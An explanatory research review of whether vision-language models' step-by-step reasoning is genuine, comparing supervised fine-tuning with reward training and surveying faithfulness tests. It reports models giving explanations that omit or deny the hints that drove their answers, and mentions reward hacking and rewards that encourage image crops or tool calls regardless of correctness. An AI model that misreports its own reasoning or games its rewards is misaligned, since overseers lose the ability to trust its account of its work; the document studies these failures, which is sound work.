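# Whether the step-by-step reasoning of vision-language models is genuine or imitated

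## What is in dispute and how these models learn to write out their reasoning

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so it can answer questions about a photograph, a chart or a geometry diagram. Many VLMs now write out a series of steps, called a rationale, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought, before they answer. Some also work on the image along the way, for instance by cropping and enlarging a region. Developers encourage these steps because they often raise scores on hard problems. The steps also appeal to users because they read like an account of how the model got to its answer.

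Researchers disagree about whether they are such an account. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a text-only model called R1-Zero without example solutions, rewarding it only for correctness and proper formatting, and reported that verification, reflection and searching for alternative approaches appeared on their own. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, contrasted "genuine" reasoning of that kind with the "pseudo reasoning paths" that a VLM learns by copying a stronger model's solutions. The suspicion of imitation comes from how the models learn to write their steps.

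### How an image becomes a written answer

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a family of openly released models, shows a common construction. The Qwen Team (2025), in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, describes three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of them into one visual token, a vector of the same size as those that stand for pieces of text. The third part is a language model. In the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the visual tokens simply take their places in the language model's context alongside the text, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains. The model then writes one text token at a time. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, put this as

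$$x_t \sim P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, \mathbf{v}, Q)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ the text so far, $\mathbf{v}$ the visual features and $Q$ the question. The difficulty is already visible in the formula. The model can consult $\mathbf{v}$ at every step, but nothing obliges it to. When it writes that a cup is red, the word may come from the image, from the question, or from the fact that it wrote "red cup" two lines earlier.

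Suppose the image shows a right triangle with legs labelled 5 cm and 12 cm, and the question asks for the perimeter. The model might write, "The legs are 5 and 12, so the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13, and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm." Only the first clause describes the picture, and the rest is arithmetic on text.

In a visual rationale, a step is an image or part of one. For example, a model asked what a product is made of may use a crop-and-zoom tool. It writes the coordinates of a region, software returns that region enlarged, and the crop enters the context as new visual tokens. Other visual steps include an auxiliary line that the model adds to a geometry diagram by writing code, and a picture of a future scene that the model generates. Su and colleagues also describe how the product example can go wrong. The model crops the wooden table under the product by mistake, then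 discusses wood grain and varnish coherently enough that its reasoning looks as careful as a correct inspection.

### Copying example solutions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\left(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\right)$$

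Here $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th of $N$ inputs, each an image with a question; $y^{(i)}$ is the example solution, including its steps; and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, would write exactly that solution. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If the model gives the token "13" a probability of 0.5 where it appears in the example, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds about 0.11.

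Every token counts equally in the loss, whether it belongs to "13" or to "wait, let me look at the diagram again". If two expert solutions have identical wording, the loss is the same even if only one of them involved a second look. A student can therefore lower its loss by learning where such phrases usually occur. But copying can also teach perception when the text depends closely enough on the picture. To predict "5" and "12" for this triangle and "8" and "15" for the next one, a student has to read the labels.

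The examples usually come from another model and are then filtered. Yu and colleagues sampled theirs from Qwen models by rejection sampling, which draws many solutions and discards the bad ones. For the variants of Qwen3-VL that write long reasoning before they answer, the Qwen Team first removed candidate solutions with wrong final results, then those with heavy repetition, mixed languages or clear signs of guessing. A solution with a wrong intermediate step but a correct final answer can pass all these filters. The team also holds that a VLM's reasoning ability comes largely from reasoning in language. In one training stage, it distilled a stronger model's outputs using only text, and it reports that this improved reasoning on image tasks too.

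### Rewarding the model's own solutions

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no solution to copy. The model samples its own, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. VLM researchers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical text. It compares several solutions to the same problem and gives solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

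$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In the triangle example, the model samples eight solutions. Three arrive at 30 cm and earn a reward of 1, and the other five earn 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so before scaling the advantage is +0.625 for a correct solution and −0.375 for a wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.484, gives about +1.29 and −0.77. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in solutions with a negative one. A clipping rule limits large changes within one update, and a penalty usually discourages drift from a reference model. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards from that group don't change the model.

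When the reward depends only on the outcome, Shao and colleagues assign the same advantage to every token of a solution. Suppose one of the three correct solutions gives the hypotenuse as 16 but then, without comment, adds 13 to the other two sides and gets 30. (Such silent corrections do occur in text-only models.) The token "16" receives +1.29, the same as the correct addition that follows. A solution that gets the geometry right but the final sum wrong receives −0.77 even for its correct use of Pythagoras' theorem.

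Training can still discourage a mistake that sometimes appears in correct solutions. If "16" appears in one of the three correct solutions and four of the five wrong ones, its advantages add up to about −1.8, so training discourages it. The problem is steps that don't affect the answer. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so a phrase that appears in all eight solutions is neither encouraged nor discouraged overall (leaving aside differences in length). Over many groups, the same is true of anything equally common in correct and wrong solutions. An idle "let me double-check the figure" can therefore survive training, as can a false remark about a part of the image that is irrelevant to the question.

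The obvious remedy is to score each step. Shao and colleagues also tried this, using a second model to rate the steps and setting each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised ratings from that point on. DeepSeek-AI decided against learned scorers for R1-Zero's reasoning because it found that, at scale, they invite reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good.

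Training with final-answer rewards raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in its reflections. As an illustration, DeepSeek-AI printed what it called an "aha moment", in which the model breaks off from solving an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, and the algebra after it repeats the same steps. The paper abridges the passage, so the missing lines may contain an error, but it is a strange example of self-correction because the printed text shows nothing being corrected.

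### Rewards for the look of reasoning

Many training schemes add a format reward. Yu and colleagues compute the total as

$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output satisfies the required layout, with the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. DeepSeek-AI gave the two parts equal weight. In neither case does the format reward depend on whether the text between the markers is true, relevant or of any use.

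The scaling in GRPO can cancel the effect of giving the format reward a weight of only 0.1. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight solutions are wrong, and seven of them have the right layout. Those seven each get a reward of 0.1, and the other gets 0. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the other, the same as if the format reward had a weight of 1. When every solution is wrong, the model can therefore learn only layout from the group. Once every solution has the right layout, the format reward adds the same amount to each and no longer affects the advantages, so its influence should fall mostly in the early part of training. Format rewards are also dispensable, since the Qwen Team used prompts to fix the output format in its reasoning RL and did without explicit format rewards.

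Models can also be rewarded for visual steps. DeepEyes, a VLM trained to zoom, receives extra reward for a tool call, according to *ViRA* (2026). Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* that such rewards encourage models to produce crops, whether or not the crops are correct or sufficient. The Qwen Team had a related problem with too few tool calls. It rewarded correct answers and, through a judge model, coherent use of what the tool returned, but early versions ended up making a single tool call regardless of the task. The team then added a third reward that compares the number of calls with a target estimated by another model. This encourages the model to look more on harder tasks, but the number of calls doesn't show whether it crops the right places.

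A rising reward is weak evidence of better reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained with GRPO on 5,000 and on 10,000 examples, the reward rose throughout training while accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell.

### Four questions in place of one

Whether the reasoning is genuine involves at least four questions that researchers can test separately. To test whether the answer depends on the image, they can remove or change the picture. To test whether it depends on the written steps, they can cut the steps short or alter them. They can check whether the model detects errors in those steps by planting a false statement and seeing what it writes next. To find out whether the steps raise accuracy, they have to compare results with and without them.

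The answers need not agree, and the clearest demonstration predates reasoning VLMs. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked with a text-only assistant of 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer on the basis of what remained. From how often the answer changed they computed a score, on which 0 means that cutting never mattered. Four of the tasks show how loosely that score tracks the benefit of the steps:

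| Task | Dependence on the steps | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |

On LogiQA, the model's answers depended on its reasoning steps, but the steps barely improved its accuracy. On HellaSwag, reasoning before answering made the model less accurate. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose slightly, although the full chain of reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

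In another experiment, Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake in one sentence of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. One sample problem was to find 24% of 30%. With "20%" planted in place of "24%", the model calculated 6%, found no such option, and wrongly chose 4.67%. This result counts as a success in showing that the answer depended on the steps, but as a failure to notice that one of them contradicted the problem. A model that ignores its own steps would have done better on this item. A correct answer after a planted error is therefore ambiguous until someone reads the reasoning, because the model may have caught the error or may never have used the sentence.

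A VLM can also reason soundly to the right answer without using the image, if the text alone is enough to solve the problem. While preparing training data, the Qwen Team discarded every illustrated mathematics problem that a text-only model could solve. For models that zoom in on parts of an image, Liu and colleagues found that corrupting the written steps changed the answers far more than swapping the crops did.

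### Plausible and faithful rationales

A plausible rationale convinces its reader. A faithful one reflects what actually produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, split faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them and not on some unstated factor, no critical cause may be missing, and the reasoning must be sound. I

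n their view a rationale need not spell out every internal computation, only the causally important ones. The last requirement is the odd one, and they grant that it isn't strict, since a model that reasons badly can still report its bad reasoning accurately.

To add 36 and 59, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) with features that carry out the calculation. When asked how it got the result, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Other researchers discovered this by tracing the model's internal activity, and Barez and colleagues cite the case. The method the model described is a valid way to add, and readers could not have known from the text alone that it left out the lookup.

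Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose that letter more often, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations justified the chosen option without mentioning the pattern. Models trained to reason at length also omit such influences. When Yanda Chen and colleagues inserted an answer into the prompt in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues' summary. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model denies seeing any hint while its answer follows the hint.

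How much these omissions prove is contested. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate the problem. That seems right to me as far as it goes

, because a missing hint bears mainly on completeness and leaves open whether the steps that do appear carried any weight.

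Later work has therefore also refined the intervention tests. *LIFT* (2025) uses Lanham and colleagues' truncation test to score each step by how much the log-probability of the answer drops when that step and everything after it are removed. Liu and colleagues extended the planted-mistake test to VLMs, corrupting the text and the image crops separately. They also trained a model whose crops better supported its answers, and found that greater faithfulness did not consistently improve accuracy.

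## Training by copying solutions compared with training by reward

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four small VLMs on worked solutions, and the models' scores on mathematics benchmarks fell, by almost half on average with the largest dataset. They attributed the drop to the models copying the style of a stronger model's reasoning without acquiring the ability behind it. They described these copied "pseudo reasoning paths" as often long-winded, hesitant, uninformative or wrong. Training with rewards alone improved three of the four models. Chen and colleagues concluded that models develop native reasoning through reinforcement learning but only learn to imitate it through supervised fine-tuning.

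The fall is large, and other groups have seen similar ones. But the way Chen and colleagues built their examples makes it hard to tell whether they found a problem with copying bad examples or with copying itself.

### A teacher that never saw the images

Chen and colleagues' dataset, VLAA-Thinking, contains 126,413 examples for SFT. For most of them, a GPT model from OpenAI first wrote a detailed caption of the image, using a general prompt that did not include the question. DeepSeek-R1, which reads only text, then received the caption and the question and wrote its reasoning and an answer. Chen and colleagues instructed it to respond as if it were looking at the picture and never to mention a caption. If it mentioned one anyway, another GPT model replaced the mention with wording such as "the image shows". A final model compared the answer with the known one, and they kept only the examples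 in which the two agreed.

One published example shows a large blue sphere and three small cylinders. The question is how many objects remain after subtracting all balls. R1 counts four objects, subtracts the sphere and correctly gets 3. It then adds, "Wait, but I should make sure there are no other balls mentioned." This check made sense for R1, which was working from a caption. But nothing is "mentioned" in a picture, so a VLM that learns to write this sentence about one is only learning a phrase that tends to follow an answer, and isn't learning to look at the picture again.

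Filtering by the final answer can't remove such sentences, but it does show how often the captions failed. Of 20,523 questions from VizWiz, a collection of visual questions asked by blind people, only 6,528 were kept. Chen and colleagues left one large set of geometry problems out of the SFT data because the captions kept describing things that weren't in the diagrams.

Of the examples, 46,969 (37%) came from LLaVA-CoT rather than R1. LLaVA-CoT is an earlier collection that divides each solution into a summary, a caption, reasoning and a conclusion.

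Chen and colleagues also sorted R1's solutions by whether they contained words such as "wait", "again", "check" or "hmm", which they took as signs of self-reflection. They reserved a set of examples with these words for RL and kept them out of the main SFT set. The search matched strings of letters, so a solution containing "against" counted as self-reflective. For a separate experiment, they gathered 55,000 solutions with these words.

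### Points and percentages

The clearest results are for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with three billion parameters, averaged over six benchmarks of mathematical and logical reasoning:

| SFT data | Average score | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | | |
| 55,000 solutions with self-reflective words | 21.3 | −10.5 | −33% |
| 25,000 filtered solutions | 21.6 | −10.2 | −32% |
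| All 126,000 solutions | 12.7 | −19.1 | −60% |

Chen and colleagues mark drops in percentage points with a percent sign, which makes them look smaller than the relative drops they give elsewhere. Across all four models, the average relative drop was 32% with 25,000 examples and 47% with 126,000. With the full dataset, the drop was nearly as large for the 7B models (45%) as for the smaller ones (47%).

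They attribute much of the harm to copied self-reflection, or "pseudo aha moments", but judging by the table, the self-reflective words don't seem to have been the main cause. Training on solutions full of "wait" and "hmm" did about as much damage as training on a smaller set without them, and much less than training on the full set, which was also supposed to exclude them.

The 25,000 examples were also unusual. Chen and colleagues kept the solutions with the highest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model, according to two Qwen models. They chose these because a model may learn more from hard examples. But a solution can also have high perplexity because it is written in a style unlike Qwen's. Training on the smaller set therefore tests the effect of using less data together with the effect of using stranger data.

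Next they tested whether RL could undo the damage. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on the 25,000 examples and then applied GRPO, which rewards a solution relative to others for the same problem. The instruction-tuned version of the model scored 32.5 with GRPO alone and 19.8 with SFT first, well below the untrained model's 28.8. The difference between the two GRPO scores is the "average 12.7% drop" in the paper's introduction, but it is a drop of 12.7 points, or 39%, for one model. (The last score in the table is also 12.7, but only by coincidence.) With SFT first, the version without instruction tuning lost 5 points, or 16%.

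Chen and colleagues also recorded the rewards of Qwen2.5-VL-3B during GRPO. After SFT on 10,000 examples, the model's average reward rose from about 0.20 to about 0.35. Without SFT, it rose from 0.05 to about 0.5. They infer that copying solutions gives a model a head start but limits which solutions it explores later. This is their best argument that SFT leaves a model stuck in imitation, because GRPO can only reinforce solutions that the model samples. They do not report how varied the sampled solutions were, which would have tested the explanation directly.

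### Other explanations for the damage

Some of the drop in scores may have little to do with reasoning. Chen and colleagues cut off every test response after 800 tokens, which may have stopped models that had learned to reason at length before they gave an answer. The limit was less likely to affect the model trained only with GRPO, which wrote the shortest responses of those compared. On two of the benchmarks, the Qwen2.5-VL models lost up to 97.9% of their score. Shallow reasoning would usually still produce some correct answers, so such a large loss suggests that many responses contained no usable answer, although strict scoring may have contributed. Qwen2-VL-7B also collapsed during SFT on the 25,000 examples, and Chen and colleagues repeated the run until the loss looked normal.

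A similar experiment from March 2025 helps to separate the causes. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, also had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions from descriptions of images, but they made sure that the descriptions covered what the question needed. A VLM first drafted a solution, then used the draft to describe the image in detail. They illustrate the difference with a bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati. Given a caption that left out the values, R1 wrote that the data was missing and suggested 34.2 as a possible answer. Given the fuller description, it correctly answered 40.1.

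Even with these better descriptions, SFT on 200,000 examples lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three mathematics benchmarks from 49.6% to 44.5%. Its responses to the problems meant for RL averaged 3,566 tokens, so an 800-token limit might cut off the responses of a model trained this way. But the same data raised the accuracy of a weaker model, Llama-3.2-11B-V, from 48.6% to 62.7% on MathVista and from 8.4% to 27.1% on MathVerse. Copying a teacher that can't see images may therefore still help a model a lot, depending on what the model can already do.

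The harm to Qwen2.5-VL-7B was also reversible. RL without any copying brought the model to 50.7%, while copying followed by RL with a generous limit on response length brought it to 47.7%. When Huang and colleagues instead started RL after copying with a tight limit and relaxed it in stages, the model reached 55.4%. Their best model was therefore trained by copying and then RL, the same sequence that Chen and colleagues found harmful.

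SFT can lower accuracy even when the solutions were written by people who could see the figures. In *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on textbook solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 100 problems from another source. Its accuracy averaged 15% over the course of SFT and 32% over the course of RL, compared with 28% before training. Overfitting may have contributed to the drop, because the model went through the same 5,000 solutions 30 times, but even its best score during SFT was 20%, below its untrained score.

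The strongest evidence for imitation comes from a much more artificial experiment. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two tasks, adding up the areas of several shapes and finding the shape nearest to a given one on a grid. They generated the solutions from formulas, so the solutions contained no misread images or lucky guesses. They then tested the model on a combined task, finding the total area of a shape and its nearest neighbour. With the problems given as text, the model got 49.4% right before this training, 0.6% after SFT on the separate tasks, and 93% after RL on them.

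In a version with images, the question changed from the total area to the largest area. The model trained by SFT scored 1.8% and the one trained by RL scored 95.8%. The SFT model presumably kept adding up areas, as its examples did, although its wrong answers aren't reported. "Imitation" should mean this kind of error, in which a model reproduces a procedure where it no longer fits. However, two narrow tasks with 4,000 examples each are close to a worst case for SFT, and RL's advantage shrank when the combined task used pictures. The same 3B model then scored only 17.4% after RL, compared with 5.8% untrained and 2.2% after SFT.

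### What counted as real reflection in early 2025

Huang and colleagues used "Pseudo-CoT" (CoT is short for chain of thought) as their term for false reasoning, meaning tidy, step-by-step solutions that lacked questioning and reflection. As evidence that their data was better, they counted the word "wait" 585,719 times in their 200,000 examples, against 2,300 times in the 100,000 examples of LLaVA-CoT. A month later, Chen and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, treating such words, when copied, as a sign of pseudo-reasoning. If "wait" can be evidence of either real or false reasoning, counting it can't establish which models reason.

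Both groups were looking for the spontaneous reflection that DeepSeek-AI had reported in R1-Zero. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) reported the first success with images. They applied GRPO to a version of Qwen2-VL-2B that had not gone through SFT, using questions about spatial relations, depth and counting. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to write things like "But wait! I can think of something else." Its accuracy on CV-Bench, a benchmark of similar questions about real photographs, rose from 31.4% to 59.5%.

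Much of that rise probably came from learning to give an answer at all. The untrained model tended to produce HTML code, and it scored 0.16% on questions about depth, where guessing between the two objects would score far higher. SFT on the same training questions brought the model to 57.8%, less than two points behind RL.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the same method to the instruction-tuned version of the model and called the result a failure. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 66.0%, higher than that of the model with the aha moment, but the reasoning became trivial. Asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, the model wrote that it would measure the distance from the camera to each object, then answered "box" without measuring anything. Freezing either the vision encoder or the language model during training still improved accuracy, but the responses remained short and trivial.

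Adding 0.001 to the reward for every token, in an attempt to get more reasoning out of the instruction-tuned model, made its responses longer but did not improve accuracy. In one example, the model located a giraffe in the foreground and then listed places where it was not, such as above or below the person, until it reached the length limit.

Ma and colleagues looked at reflection more systematically. They trained two Qwen models on two datasets, repeated each run three times and counted uses of 15 words and phrases such as "re-check", "verify" and "wait". Responses containing these words became more common as responses got longer, but neither trend reliably matched changes in accuracy. In two of the four settings, responses got shorter while accuracy rose. In another, reflection became more frequent, but the share of reflective responses that were correct stayed between 20% and 30%. Most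 of the improvement came from responses without reflection.

They also point out that models already write such passages before RL, and that reward training makes them more common. This weakens the contrast between copied and native reflection. If the base model learned "let me re-examine this" from text written by people or other models, RL has increased the use of an imitated phrase rather than produced a new one, though the increase may still be useful.

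### The reply in defence of copying

In December 2025, Yu and colleagues challenged the claim that SFT harms reasoning. They trained four Qwen models on about 50,000 worked solutions, on about 30,000 problems with rewards, or on both in turn. The two sets come from the same source but aren't the same examples. The average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
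|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

SFT improved every model, and SFT before GRPO was better than GRPO alone. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 8 points here, but lost between 10 and 19 in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used somewhat different benchmarks and scoring, so the sizes of these changes aren't comparable, but a difference in scoring is unlikely to explain why one group found a loss of a third and the other a gain of a fifth.

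SFT did best where models were weak or data was scarce. With 2,000 examples it matched GRPO with 20,000. Yu and colleagues argue that a weak model gets nearly every attempt wrong, which leaves GRPO with few right answers to compare with the wrong ones. GRPO kept improving as data increased, while SFT levelled off, and for the strongest model GRPO did slightly better. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, the strongest model did best without any SFT, though the difference was a negligible 0.1 points.

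The comparison is uneven because the SFT solutions came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so the weaker models learned from stronger ones. With GRPO, a model learns only from its own attempts. SFT may work better for small models mostly because the solutions they copy come from a stronger model.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the difference between copying and reward becomes blurred. It was one of its own teachers, and Yu and colleagues kept only its good solutions. Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ writes a solution $o$ to a problem $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(o \mid x)$ and receives a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. The direction in which training should move the parameters to increase the average reward is

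$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\,\big]$$

Wrong solutions have $r = 0$ and contribute nothing to the update, so the first step of the simplest kind of reward training moves the model in the same direction as SFT on its own correct solutions. After that, RL draws new solutions from the changed model. GRPO also makes wrong solutions less likely. These differences are real, but they are hardly enough to class SFT as imitation and RL as thought.

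These models may have escaped the earlier failures because teacher and student were similar. Yu and colleagues found that training on solutions from another source lowered accuracy on general visual benchmarks more than training on solutions from Qwen models. They did not run this comparison on mathematics, but the result fits the earlier failures fairly well. R1's traces and textbook solutions are both unlike what Qwen writes, and Chen and colleagues had picked the solutions that Qwen was least likely to write.

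Neither method was consistently better on transfer to other tasks. SFT did somewhat better than GRPO on text-only benchmarks. The two were close on five benchmarks of general visual questions, where the strongest model got worse after every kind of training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that all these experiments used Qwen models and mathematical training. The experiments measured accuracy, so they show that copying need not reduce it, but they don't rule out that a model can score well while copying phrases that don't help it reach the answer.

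### What reward training changes inside the model

Comparing models' parameters may distinguish the two kinds of training if comparing accuracy can't. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, examined three VLMs whose developers had released versions from before and after RL. All three belong to the Qwen family and had gone through SFT first, so the study concerns what RL adds to SFT, not whether RL alone would do better.

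The researchers divided the language model's 28 layers into early, middle and late blocks. To find where the model uses visual information, they took pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as a word or the number of objects, and swapped the visual tokens at one layer to see if the answer changed. Recognising objects depended mainly on the early layers, and reading or counting on the early and middle ones. To find which layers matter for reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model solved mathematics problems in text, and found that skipping late layers hurt performance the most.

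The researchers then copied blocks from the RL version into the SFT version without further training and measured three abilities. "Vision" is the share of general visual questions that a model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black one. "Vision-to-reasoning" is the share of illustrated mathematics problems that a model solves both from the image and from a written description paired with a black image. "Reasoning" is accuracy on mathematics problems in text. The table gives the scores of the SFT version, the SFT version with the RL version's middle and late layers, and the full RL version.

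| Model | Ability | SFT | SFT with RL's middle and late layers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | Vision | 47 | 42 | 42 |
| | Vision-to-reasoning | 55 | 59 | 61 |
| | Reasoning | 78 | 81 | 78 |
| MMR1 | Vision | 44 | 37 | 50 |
| | Vision-to-reasoning | 46 | 51 | 54 |
| | Reasoning | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | Vision | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| | Vision-to-reasoning | 56 | 59 | 59 |
| | Reasoning | 81 | 85 | 88 |

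RL improved vision-to-reasoning in all three models. The transplant carried over all of that gain in ReVisual-R1 and about two-thirds of it in the other two. Vision improved in one model and declined in two. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that RL mainly refines how the middle and late layers connect visual information to reasoning. This fits their finding that the tokens of the written reasoning attended more to the visual tokens after RL, mostly in the later layers.

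The decline in the vision score is hard to interpret because the score can also fall when a model gets better at guessing. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image and would get 20 of those right with a black image too. Its score is 40. If training improves its guessing so that it gets 25 of the 60 right with a black image, the score falls to 35, although the model sees as well as before. Vision-to-reasoning, by contrast, can rise just because the model has become better at mathematics.

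Some of the other transplants are hard to reconcile with the conclusion. In MMR1, transplanting only the early layers raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, far above the full RL model's 62, which shouldn't happen if early layers contribute little to reasoning. Every score in this test is a whole number, which would fit samples of about a hundred questions. At that size, the standard error of a score near 50% is about five points, so several of the smaller gains could be due to chance, though chance is somewhat less likely because they go in the same direction in all three models.

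Li, Li and Zhou also repeated the RL training of OpenMMReasoner with one block of layers frozen at a time, to test whether changes to the later layers are necessary. In this test, RL raised reasoning from 26 to 34 and vision-to-reasoning from 21 to 29. With the late layers frozen, the scores were 34 and 27, so nearly all the improvement remained. Freezing the middle layers gave 38 and 29, but reduced vision from 33 to 25. They state that the gains depend causally on the middle and late layers. Their figures show that changes in those layers can produce some of the gains, but give little reason to think that RL couldn't have achieved them by changing other layers.

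### Whether reward training earns the word "genuine"

Chen and colleagues call the aha moments of their RL models "authentic". Their evidence is how often four expressions, including "wait" and "double-check", appear in models they had not trained on R1's solutions. They treat reflection as authentic if nobody supplied it in the preceding stage of training. But they started mostly from instruction-tuned models, which Alibaba had already put through SFT. In their case study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes "re-evaluate" before they have trained it, and still gets the answer wrong. They also found that more aha moments did not mean higher scores.

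A better standard would be whether the model can adapt what it has learned. Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment with shapes is good evidence that RL meets this standard, because only the RL-trained model could adapt when they changed the question. The evidence from ordinary benchmarks is weaker, because Yu and colleagues found that SFT transferred about as well as RL when the solutions came from a similar model.

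"Genuine" can also mean that the written steps produce the answer, but the training comparisons provide little evidence about this. Nobody in these studies altered a step to see if the answer would change. The closest evidence comes from the model that wrote that it would measure distances and then just answered "box". It was trained by reward on its own attempts, with no R1 solutions to copy, and its accuracy rose by ten points while its reasoning was reduced to a stock phrase.

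## What models do when their written reasoning contradicts the image

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) used 3,000 questions to test whether ten openly released reasoning VLMs check their reasoning against the image. They placed one false sentence about the image at the start of a model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. The image stayed in the context, so the correct information was available throughout.

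In one example, Kimi-VL-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is asked the colour of a black cap in a photograph. It normally answers "black", but it answers "red" when its reasoning opens with a false sentence describing the cap as red. When a written description replaces the photograph, it answers "black" even with the same false sentence.

### Controls for a single false sentence

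A wrong answer after a false sentence could also occur because the model can't make out the colour, or because any inserted text disrupts its reasoning. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran each question in four versions: with nothing inserted, with a neutral sentence ("Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question."), with a true statement about the image, and with a false version of that statement. The neutral sentence measures the harm done by the insertion itself. The true statement tests whether the model can handle a factual claim in that position when the claim is correct.

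They then counted only the questions that a model answered correctly both with nothing inserted and with the true statement. If $\mathcal{C}$ is this set, the two main measures are

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{correct answers after the false sentence}}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

$$\text{adoption} = \frac{\text{answers implied by the false sentence}}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

The remaining responses gave other wrong answers or ran out of space. Kimi-VL-A3B, for example, qualified on 786 of the 1,000 questions about photographs. After the false sentence, it answered about 156 of those correctly (a recovery rate of 19.8%) and gave the false answer to about 619 (an adoption rate of 78.8%).

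A third of the questions are about natural scenes, mostly the colour, material or state of an object. Another third are about charts, and the false sentence misstates a plotted value. The last third are competition mathematics problems that the researchers turned into page images, and the false sentence misstates a printed quantity. The table gives recovery rates in percent. The last column covers natural scenes with a written description in place of the photograph, and includes only questions that a model could solve in both forms.

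| Model | Scenes | Charts | Mathematics | Scenes as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 84.0 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.7 | 80.8 | 92.3 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.0 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 52.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 57.8 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 92.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 57.2 | 87.7 | 69.0 | 96.9 |
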